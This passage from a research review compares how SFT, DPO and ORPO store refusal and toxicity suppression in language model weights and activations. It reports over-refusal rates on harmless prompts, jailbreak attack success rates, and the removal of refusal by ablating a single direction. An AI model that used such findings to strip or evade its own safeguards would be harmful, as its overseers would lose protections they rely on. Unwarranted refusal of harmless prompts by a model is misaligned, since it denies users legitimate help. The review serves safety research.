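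Mukherjee and colleagues had proposed a different cause, that training changes few weights when the data resemble what the model would already write. The data always do in on-policy training, where the model learns from answers it has just generated. They found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left less than 8% unchanged. If they are right, the loss is not the cause, since SFT can change few weights and DPO can change most of them. But these runs also differed in their models and training settings.

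In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar varied these factors separately. They trained a small Llama model to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher model, on answers written either by the small model itself or by the teacher. At a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed within a narrow tolerance of their old values, compared with 52% to 60% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Under matched settings, training on the small model's own answers never produced a sparser update than training on the teacher's. The teacher came from the same model family and the tasks were reasoning problems, so the experiment does not directly test training on human-written refusals. It does show that changing the learning rate can make a large difference to sparsity even when the training method stays the same.

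The learning rate may not explain everything, though. The table combines Mukherjee and colleagues' percentages with the learning rates that Piskorz and colleagues collected for the same models. KTO is a preference method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Model | Weights unchanged | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Three models, 7B to 70B | 6–15% | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
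| ORPO | Mistral 7B | 76.9% | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The ORPO model is an exception. 77% of its weights were unchanged, even though its learning rate was higher than the one used for Tulu 3 8B's SFT, it started from a pretrained network, it learned from answers it hadn't written, and most of its loss was ordinary imitation. The number of training steps and the magnitude of the weights probably matter too, and both differ across these models.

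Some evidence suggests that the loss itself makes a difference. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the gradients of the DPO and SFT losses in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of the gradient entries were close to zero for DPO, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT, because whatever the preferred and rejected answers share cancels out, as described earlier. However, sparse gradients don't have to produce sparse changes in the weights. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its own recent size, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move about as far as one with a large gradient.

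Even where the changes are sparse, their location may reveal little about what the model learned. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs had changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They attribute the overlap to the structure of the pretrained model. If the starting model partly determines which weights change, training in two different dispositions could change many of the same weights. The changes themselves may still differ, since *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates from separate reinforcement learning runs do not converge on shared main directions, whereas SFT updates do.

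None of these comparisons isolates refusal, and many of the reinforcement learning runs taught mathematics or coding. The comparisons therefore do not show that preference training stores refusal in fewer weights than SFT. A fair test would train copies of one model on the same refusals, one copy with each loss, using the same number of steps, learning rate and precision.

### Safety training in a synthetic grammar

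In 2024 Jain and colleagues came closer to such a test by applying every method to the same starting model. They used a small transformer and an artificial language, which let them control exactly what made a request unsafe. Each input had task tokens, which stood for operations such as "design", and text tokens, which stood for the things to operate on. A probabilistic grammar (a set of rules, each with a probability, for building sequences) generated the text tokens. The model had to transform the text as the task tokens specified.

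Jain and colleagues marked certain combinations of task and text as unsafe, although neither part made an input unsafe by itself. This mirrors real requests, where designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is harmless but designing a bomb is not. They first trained the model to follow all instructions, and then to answer unsafe ones with a single "null" token. For this second stage they compared SFT, DPO and unlearning. Their version of unlearning raised the probability of the preferred answer while directly lowering that of the other one.

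They measured how well each model separated the two kinds of input. If $a$ is the average activation for an input at some layer, and $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ are the averages over unsafe and safe inputs, the measure is

$$\tau = \lVert a - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a - \mu_S \rVert$$

The measure is negative for inputs closer to the unsafe average and positive for inputs closer to the safe average. All three methods produced two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. They were also further apart after DPO at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ than at $10^{-5}$, so both the method and the strength of training affected the separation.

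Safety training also changed the shape of the clusters. Afterward, the strongest direction in the unsafe cluster accounted for nearly 62% of its variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. In terms of the stable rank used earlier, that is about 1.6 for the unsafe activations and 8.3 for the safe ones, each measured around its own cluster's average. The setup made a low stable rank likely for the unsafe cluster because every refusal was the same token, which gave the targets a stable rank of exactly 1. The experiment can't show whether DPO and SFT would differ if the refusals were varied.

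To find what separated the clusters, Jain and colleagues looked at the change in the first MLP matrix of the last two blocks:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{safety}} - W_{\text{instruct}}$$

They measured the angle $\theta$ between each of the main output directions of $\Delta W$ and the space of outputs that the original matrix could produce. The sine of that angle gives the size of the part lying outside the space. It was large after safety training, and much larger than after further training on ordinary instructions, which means safety training had added outputs that the original matrix could barely produce. The comparison with ordinary training matters because this matrix maps its input to a longer vector, so even a random direction would lie mostly outside the original space.

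When the researchers multiplied the weight change $\Delta W$ by the activations that reach it, the result was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. This difference was larger under DPO than under SFT. Successful jailbreaks, inputs built to get around a refusal, produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ hardly affected them.

These are correlations between weights and activations, so Jain and colleagues also ran an interpolation test. They replaced the original matrix with

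$$W_{\text{instruct}} + \alpha\, \Delta W$$

and varied $\alpha$. At 0 the matrix is the original one, at 1 it is the safety-trained one, and above 1 it goes further in the same direction than training did. Raising $\alpha$ pushed the safe and unsafe clusters apart. Going past 1 made the SFT model more robust to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. SFT had apparently found a useful direction in weight space and stopped short along it. This fits the earlier calculation, in which SFT's push fades as the refusal becomes likely while DPO's continues, and it suggests that in this setting the two methods differed more in degree than in kind.

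The researchers then looked for the same patterns in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B by comparing each pretrained model with its chat version on 500 safe and unsafe instructions in plain English. The chat models separated safe from unsafe instructions more clearly, and their weight changes also tended to lie outside the original output space. But each comparison covers all of the chat model's post-training, both SFT and preference learning, so the finding that DPO separates the clusters more strongly than SFT comes only from the artificial language.

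### Swapping aligned weights into unaligned models

Weight differences are more informative when researchers copy them from one model to another and observe the behaviour. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari did this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026) with two pairs of open models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They used only requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered.

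The first pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the reasoning model it came from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models have 28 layers. The table shows the pair's results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |
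| MLP weights of layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

The second pair was Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned on safety data. On three sets of 30 harmful requests, copying the MLP weights produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, and copying the attention weights produced 5, 0 and 0.

Zong and colleagues conclude that MLP weights carry most of the refusal that can be transferred, which agrees with the changes Jain and colleagues found in MLP matrices. But MLP blocks are also much larger than the attention matrices. In the Qwen-based pair, they hold about seven times as many weights, so 61 refusals from MLP weights against 8 from attention weights is roughly proportional to their size. In the Llama pair, they hold about four times as many weights, and the total refusals were 42 against 5, so the MLP weights there contributed more than their share.

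The researchers also concluded that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network. They divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that increased refusal most. They ran this search on two pairs of models, using the same three sets of requests for each pair, and the block covering layers 8 to 11 came first all six times.

The evidence supports only a modest peak around layers 8 to 11, with a good deal of the effect elsewhere. In the Llama pair, no single block produced any refusals on one set of requests, so a tie-break based on other safe answers decided which block came first. In the RealSafe pair, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for the next best block and 61 for the full MLP transplant. The second half of that network, which doesn't include layers 8 to 11, produced nearly twice as many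 refusals as the first half, whereas in the Llama pair the first half was much more effective.

The blocks also interacted. In the RealSafe pair, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals and layers 16 to 19 alone produced at most 7, but together they produced 29. The earlier ten-layer example would behave similarly, because its layers add to one signal that has to reach a threshold. In five of the six searches, adding another block reduced the number of refusals at least once. Some of these drops were small, such as from 18 to 17 out of 30, and the models' answers were sampled randomly, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

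Jain and colleagues found the clearest separation in the deepest layers, while the most effective single block in Zong and colleagues' tests was in earlier layers. These results are compatible because the residual stream carries forward whatever earlier layers add. A difference written in layer 10 can still be visible in layer 25, and later layers may amplify it. Zong and colleagues didn't compare training methods, so their results cannot show whether DPO would have placed refusal in different layers than SFT did.

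### Changed weights and behaviour

A changed weight may have no effect on the behaviour of interest. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the changed weights were enough to reproduce the effect of DPO by repeating the training with all other weights frozen. The resulting model matched the first DPO-trained model almost exactly and did slightly better on tests of reasoning and knowledge, so training the other weights had contributed little. But they tested the changed weights only as one set, which does not show which of them were necessary, and they did not measure refusal.

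Altaf's control experiment shows that the size and stable rank of an update can be nearly the same whether or not the model learns the intended preference. Altaf ran DPO twice on the same pairs of answers, the second time with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model preferred the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, while the second stayed at chance. Their updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank, though they differed in a comparison that took the sign of each change into account.

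The size of an update is also a poor guide to its effect. Altaf replaced the update that turns the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B into its chat version with random changes of equal size. The random changes lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 59.5% to about 5%, whereas the real update raised it slightly. Researchers have to intervene on the changes to find out which ones matter. Zong and colleagues did this with whole blocks, and others have done it with the neurons that DPO changes when it reduces toxicity (see "What probes and activation comparisons show").

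A small change to the weights can also have a large effect. Altaf measured the weight changes in OLMo-2 1B, the model in which Labunets tested how easily refusal can be removed. The SFT stage changed the weights by 9.8% of their size. The DPO stage changed them by less than 0.5% and left 39% of the stored weights unchanged. Yet removing a single direction eliminated much more of the model's refusal after the DPO stage than before it.

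## What probes and activation comparisons show

The size and position of a weight change reveal little about its effect, so researchers also compare a model's activations before and after training. They look for a direction in the activations that tracks a property such as truth, harm or toxicity, and check whether post-training has moved it. Some of these directions hardly change, while others look very different afterwards. This may depend as much on what the model learned during pretraining as on the post-training method.

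### How a probe works and what it can prove

The simplest probe needs only two averages. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, built one for truth from short factual statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They averaged the activations at the last token of the true statements, did the same for the false ones, and subtracted:

$$t = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

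This is a difference in means, like the refusal direction defined earlier. To classify a new statement with activation $h$, the probe computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(h \cdot t)$$

Suppose each activation has two entries, and the averages are (1, 3) for true statements and (−1, 3) for false ones. Then $t$ is (2, 0). A new statement with activation (0.5, −2) gets a score of 1, and the probe gives it a 73% probability of being true. The second entry doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for both groups.

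*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two reasons why a probe's high accuracy does not prove that the model uses the property. The probe may have found something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, and later layers may not use the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes control tasks, in which researchers assign meaningless but consistent labels to words. Probes often learn these labels well because activations carry so much information about individual words. Low accuracy does not prove that the property is absent, because a nonlinear probe can sometimes recover structure that a linear one misses, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

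In research on refusal, harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in vocabulary as well as in harm, so a probe meant to detect harm may be detecting vocabulary instead. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) therefore compares 38 ways of reading harm from the activations of 15 models with classifiers that use only the text, and with the models' own behaviour. At the same rate of false alarms, the activation readers were no better than watching how the model responds.

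To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features first by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features ranked near the top both times.

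When Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from both rankings, between 13% and 27% of the answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, although these features had the largest effect on the probe's own score. Removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's direction as a whole does influence the model's answers, but much of what the probe reads has little to do with what the model does. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3 14B, where probes could often read how concepts were nested, but changing the directions they found had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

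### Truth and refusal before and after post-training

Du and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the pretrained base model, a version the Tulu 3 project trained with SFT alone, and Meta's fully trained Instruct model. They built each truth probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table compares how accurately (in percent) a probe built on the base model and a probe built on the trained model itself classified each trained model's activations.

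| Test statements | SFT model, own probe | SFT model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Element symbols | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

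The base model's probe was never more than 2.3 points worse than the trained model's own, and it was often slightly better. The directions were also very similar across the three versions. In a second model family, Mistral-7B, the base probe scored at most 0.2 points lower on the Instruct model.

The researchers also checked that the models use this direction. They added it to the activations or subtracted it to flip the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and measured how much of the largest possible change this produced. In the two trained Llama models, the base model's direction produced 66% to 92% of that change, and each trained model's own direction came within four percentage points of the base direction's result.

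Factual knowledge also stayed where it was. Du and colleagues copied activations from a true statement into a matching false one, one layer and token at a time, and mapped where this moved the answer towards "TRUE". The base model's map correlated with those of the trained Llama models at about 0.98 or more, although the researchers had set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, which makes the maps rather coarse. Copying activations from the base model into a trained model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training seems to have kept the old representations and added new ones.

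The base Llama model's refusal direction, by contrast, had very low cosine similarity with the refusal directions of both trained models. It also worked poorly in place of the Instruct model's own direction when the researchers tried to remove refusal (see "Removing a direction from the activations"). They conclude that post-training preserves the truth direction and changes the refusal direction.

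The researchers measured the truth directions at the same layer and token position in every Llama model, but for the refusal directions they chose the position that worked best in each model. All three refusal positions were in layer 11, four tokens from the end of the prompt in the base model, two in the SFT model and one in the Instruct model. The base model also received a plain "User" and "Assistant" format instead of the official chat template. Some of the low similarity between the refusal directions may therefore come from these differences in token position and prompt format.

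The token position where a direction is measured affects what it represents. Following earlier work, *HARC* measures the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* also found separate representations of harmfulness and refusal at these two positions, across more models. The base model's direction comes from a point closer to the end of the request, so it may represent harmfulness more and refusal less.

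The two properties also differ in kind. The truth direction tracks whether a statement is true, but a model can represent a statement as false and still assert it, as Gemma did when Tiwari and colleagues told it to answer wrongly. Honesty would be the disposition to act on that representation. The truth direction is therefore most like the harmfulness direction, while refusal is closer to honesty. Du and colleagues did not test whether a harmfulness direction survives post-training or whether an honesty direction changes.

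The OLMo-3 study described earlier suggests that this distinction explains a good part of the contrast, since moral representations formed before post-training and the refusal direction formed mostly during it. If that holds more widely, a model learns to recognise truth and harm in pretraining and mainly learns how to respond in post-training. How much a training method changes the network would then depend on whether the target disposition already existed, and two methods might have similar effects for one disposition but different effects for another.

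Training may also somewhat change how a model recognises harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested pruning, which removes weights, as a way to reduce harmful output. In aligned models, pruning sharply reduced harmful output with little loss of other abilities, while in pretrained models the trade-off was worse. The paper concludes that alignment also reorganises how the model encodes harmfulness. However, the better trade-offs coincided with more refusals after pruning, so it is hard to separate a change in the encoding of harm from a change in refusal.

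Du and colleagues compared an SFT-only model with an Instruct model from a different developer, who used different data, so their results do not isolate the effect of adding preference training to SFT. Their clearest result on this question is that both models kept the base model's truth direction.

### Refusal in pretrained models

Models also refuse some harmful requests before post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that pretrained models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while the corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%. In Du and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful prompts.

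One explanation is that recent pretraining data contain conversations with chatbots, including their refusals. This may account for much of the refusal in newer models, but probably not all of it. In the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too*, the researchers report that Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests, though it often produced nonsense. When they added a short description of a helpful and polite assistant to the prompt, it refused all of them, though some were what they call "incompetent refusals". A pretrained model can evidently refuse when asked to continue a dialogue in which refusing is plausible.

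How much post-training has to add depends on the pretrained model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, Kissane and colleagues found that a refusal direction controls refusal both before and after chat training, and that chat training reinforces the existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1 7B, they found evidence that chat training does more than reinforce an existing mechanism. That model's pretraining data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they cannot include ChatGPT's refusals.

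Du and colleagues tested the same Qwen and Gemma models and concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction. This does not necessarily contradict Kissane and colleagues' result, because the two groups ran opposite tests. Kissane and colleagues took a direction from the chat model and used it to control the base model, while Du and colleagues took one from the base model and tried to control the chat model.

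Both results could hold even if the underlying mechanism stayed the same. Suppose one axis of the activations represents the topic of a prompt and another represents refusal. In the base model, which seldom refuses, harmful and harmless prompts differ by 4 units in topic and 1 in refusal. In the chat model, they differ by 1 in topic and 6 in refusal. The two difference-in-means directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.4. Adding the chat direction to the base model pushes it strongly towards refusal. Removing the base direction from the chat model leaves about 90% of its refusal signal, because the base direction mostly represents topic. In this example, the refusal axis is the same in both models, and post-training has only strengthened the signal along it.

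It is uncertain whether real models behave like this, but the example shows that a low cosine similarity between difference-in-means directions is weak evidence of a new mechanism. The choice of base model may also affect comparisons of training methods. If the base model already refuses half of all harmful requests, SFT and DPO may both be amplifying something that exists in the model. A comparison that starts from LLaMA 1 might give a different answer, because each method would have to create more of the refusal behavior.

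### How DPO reduces toxicity

Toxicity is a useful contrast to refusal because pretraining clearly teaches it and later training has to suppress it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of how DPO suppresses toxicity. The account is based on GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 24 layers and 4,096 MLP neurons per layer.

Their analysis treats an MLP block as a sum of contributions from its neurons:

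$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it activates, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. ("Value" here is a technical term unrelated to human values.) The activation $m_i$ sets the size of the contribution, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, which reached 94% accuracy, on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. They then searched for the neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these neurons promoted insults and swear words. To test whether the probe's direction affected the model's output, they subtracted it from the last layer's activations while the model generated text, and the average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245. DPO on pairs of toxic and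 non-toxic continuations reduced the score to 0.208.

In this model, DPO bypassed the toxic value vectors and left them almost unchanged. Every weight matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The residual stream that reached the toxic neurons had shifted by a small offset, so it matched their keys less well and activated them less. Reactivating these neurons returned the toxicity score to 0.458, about where it had started.

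The offset came from small changes to many neurons in earlier MLP blocks. Most of their value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but inactive neurons in GPT-2 have activations slightly below zero, which reverses the sign of their contribution. If a neuron's value vector moves by −0.1 along some direction and its activation is −0.05, it contributes +0.005, and a thousand such neurons contribute 5. The result resembles an approximation by Jafari and colleagues, who describe DPO as adding roughly one fixed vector to the final activation, although their formula is exact only at the token where the preferred and rejected answers diverge.

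*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, later found part of this account incomplete. The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each pretrained model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO averages and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect. The table shows each result as a share of DPO's total reduction in toxicity, calculated from the paper's scores. Its last column covers a much larger set of neurons in four groups, described below.

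| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share from 256 toxic neurons | Share from all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons explain only a small part of the reduction, especially in Llama and Gemma, but they are unusually influential for their number. In GPT-2 Medium, 256 toxic neurons, about 0.26% of the total, account for almost a quarter of the reduction.

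To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how DPO changed each neuron's contribution along the toxicity probe. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity, and the others contributed more. These opposing changes largely cancelled out, leaving a net reduction. The researchers sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. The next table shows each group's share.

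| Model | Towards toxicity, positive activation | Towards toxicity, negative activation | Away from toxicity, positive activation | Away from toxicity, negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 6.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4% | 24.4% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 28.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7% | 20.3% | 20.2% | 29.8% |

DPO lowered the activations of neurons that pointed towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that pointed away from it. Copying the new activations of all four groups into the pretrained model reproduced 85% to 121% of DPO's effect. The figure can exceed 100% because the copy leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic.

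The division into four groups explains little by itself. The groups cover every possible combination of two signs, so every neuron that contributes less toxicity must fall into one of them. If the signs were random and half of all neurons had negative activations, each group would hold 25%, which is almost exactly the split in Llama. GPT-2's shares are uneven largely because 87% of its neurons have negative activations. Because the value vectors hardly moved, the direction of the activation changes also follows from how the groups are defined. The evidence does establish that DPO's effect is spread over a very large number of neurons.

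Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is more informative because it did not use activations from after DPO. They took the 55% of neurons in each group most closely aligned with the probe and changed their activations by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity. Toxicity fell to the same level as under DPO in Llama and to a lower level in the other three models, though the quality of the text also fell somewhat. The reduction in toxicity is distributed over neurons and layers, but the small changes that produce it can all be defined relative to one direction. Using a single direction may be a simplification, because when the researchers split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, many neurons reduced it along one and increased it along another.

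Lee and colleagues suggested that the training method causes the changes to spread across the network. RLHF and DPO penalize drift from a reference model, so changing every part of the network a little may incur the smallest penalty. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such penalty, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning produced localized "wrappers" in the late layers of a model trained on synthetic tasks. If they are right, DPO would distribute a disposition across more layers than SFT would.

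However, nobody tested this by training on the same toxicity data with SFT. The penalty applies to the model's outputs and does not directly limit the weights, so it need not spread the changes evenly. A low learning rate could also keep every change small, as it seems to do in the comparisons of released models. Yang and colleagues expect that SFT may also work through distributed shifts, but they did not test this.

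Jain and colleagues used an artificial grammar to compare activations under the two methods directly, and found that DPO separated safe from unsafe inputs more widely than SFT did. They also measured how much the score of the model's top answer responded to small changes in the input. Safety training made the model less sensitive on unsafe inputs and more sensitive on safe ones, and the drop on unsafe inputs was larger after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. Jailbreaks were also harder to construct against the DPO and unlearning models. Jain and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity to the lack of variety in refusals. That may explain why sensitivity fell, but not why it fell further under DPO, because every method in their experiment had the same single refusal token as its target.

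Neither SFT nor DPO has a loss term that refers to the activations, so neither directly trains the model to erase what it has learned about toxic text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that includes such a term. It uses the same kind of pairs as DPO but adds a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish toxic from benign continuations by their internal representations at each token. Training then removes the features that make this distinction possible, while a separate penalty protects the model's general use of language. The choice of method should affect storage more when the loss targets the activations, though this method is designed for erasure, unlike the preference training in ordinary chat models.

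### The claim that alignment sits in one layer

The toxicity studies found small changes spread over most of the network. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about preference training in general, finding that its effect is concentrated in the middle layers and in a few directions. The experiment used the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, its Instruct version, and 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

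For each pair, Chaudhury measured how much more probable the preferred answer was than the rejected one:

$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$$

Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, widened this gap most at the middle layers and only a little at the early and late layers. Copying in the other direction had little effect, as did copying random activations or the model's own.

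Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to find which layers best predicted the effect. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient. It was −0.18, so a larger difference between the two models at that layer went with a smaller gain, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the layer carries the alignment. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest. Differences in neighbouring layers are likely to be correlated because the residual stream carries them forward, so the selection of layer 8 alone is weak evidence that the other layers do not matter.

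The evidence that only a few directions are involved is no stronger. Chaudhury rebuilt the tuned model's activations at layer 9 from their four strongest components, and patching these in had about the same effect as patching in the full activations (161.6 against 160.3). These components account for about 15% of the variance according to the text, but the accompanying table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. Chaudhury also derived the components from the tuned model's activations rather than from the difference between the two models, so they may reflect general features of the network that have little to do with alignment.

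The small effect in the late layers is also puzzling. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding remain, so the base model should behave almost exactly like the tuned one. A small effect there would mean that the two models hardly differ on these pairs, and the large effect in the middle layers could then come partly from running one model's activations through the other model's layers. This objection would not apply if each patch replaced only what a layer adds to the stream, but it is unclear from the description of the method which kind of patch was used.

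It is also unclear which training method the result reflects. Chaudhury says in one place that the tuned model came from supervised fine-tuning, but labels it as DPO in the main figure. The study had no second tuned model for comparison, so even a clean result would have shown only where Meta's entire post-training had its effect in one small model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that safety has no separate subspace and is entangled with the model's other behaviour. In the weight transplants described earlier, some layers had a modestly larger effect on refusal, but much of the effect came from other layers. A middle layer may well be a good place to intervene on a model's preferences, but 80 pairs and one model are not enough to show that preference training stores them there.

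## One controlled comparison of three methods

Most of the studies described so far looked at a single training method or compared finished models that differed in many ways. Nguyen and colleagues instead applied SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO to the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, then compared the nine resulting models. This is the most direct test of the question so far. They found differences inside the network, and the clearest was between SFT and reasoning-augmented SFT, even though those two methods use the same loss.

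### What the comparison held fixed

The researchers trained all the weights with every method, using a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a batch size of 128 and three passes through the data. Differences in learning rate therefore can't explain differences between the methods here, though they may explain much of the gap in weight changes between released SFT and DPO models.

The data were less well matched. The SFT models learned from 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were ordinary instructions and 4,000 came from BeaverTails, a public collection of safety-related questions and answers. The reasoning-augmented models used the same prompts, with answers that included reasoning written by GPT-4o. This set came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026). ORPO also needs a rejected answer for each prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a set of 11,179 examples from the original BeaverTails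 collection.

The ORPO set appears to contain no ordinary instructions. If so, the ORPO models were trained on almost three times as many safety examples as the others and had much less training in being helpful. They also trained for about 260 steps, compared with about 470 for the other two methods. Any difference between ORPO and SFT could therefore come from the data or the number of steps as well as from the loss.

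### Attack success and over-refusal

For WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, the table shows the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier. The 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts were harmful requests in disguise, and the 420 StrongREJECT prompts included direct harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The last column gives the percentage of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts that the model refused.

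| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
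| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success in all three models, although its lead over reasoning-augmented SFT on StrongREJECT in Qwen is too small to be meaningful. The extra safety examples may account for some of its advantage. SFT refused more harmless prompts than ORPO in every model, although Nguyen and colleagues treat over-refusal as ORPO's main failing. Reasoning-augmented SFT refused the fewest in Gemma and Qwen. The researchers counted over-refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed refusals with unusual wording.

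Hu and colleagues also compared ordinary and reasoning-augmented safety training in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 9.2% after ordinary safety SFT and 5.4% after reasoning-augmented SFT. The gap was wider in Mistral-7B, at 30.2% versus 6.6%. General knowledge scores stayed within two points in Llama.

It is less clear that these models refuse because of the reasoning they write. In about 15% of the failures that Hu and colleagues examined, the reasoning and the final answer disagreed about whether to comply. Their final models were trained with a form of DPO as well as on the reasoning data. When prompted to skip the reasoning, these models remained about as safe, so at least some of their refusal does not depend on the written reasoning.

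### Refusal directions under the three methods

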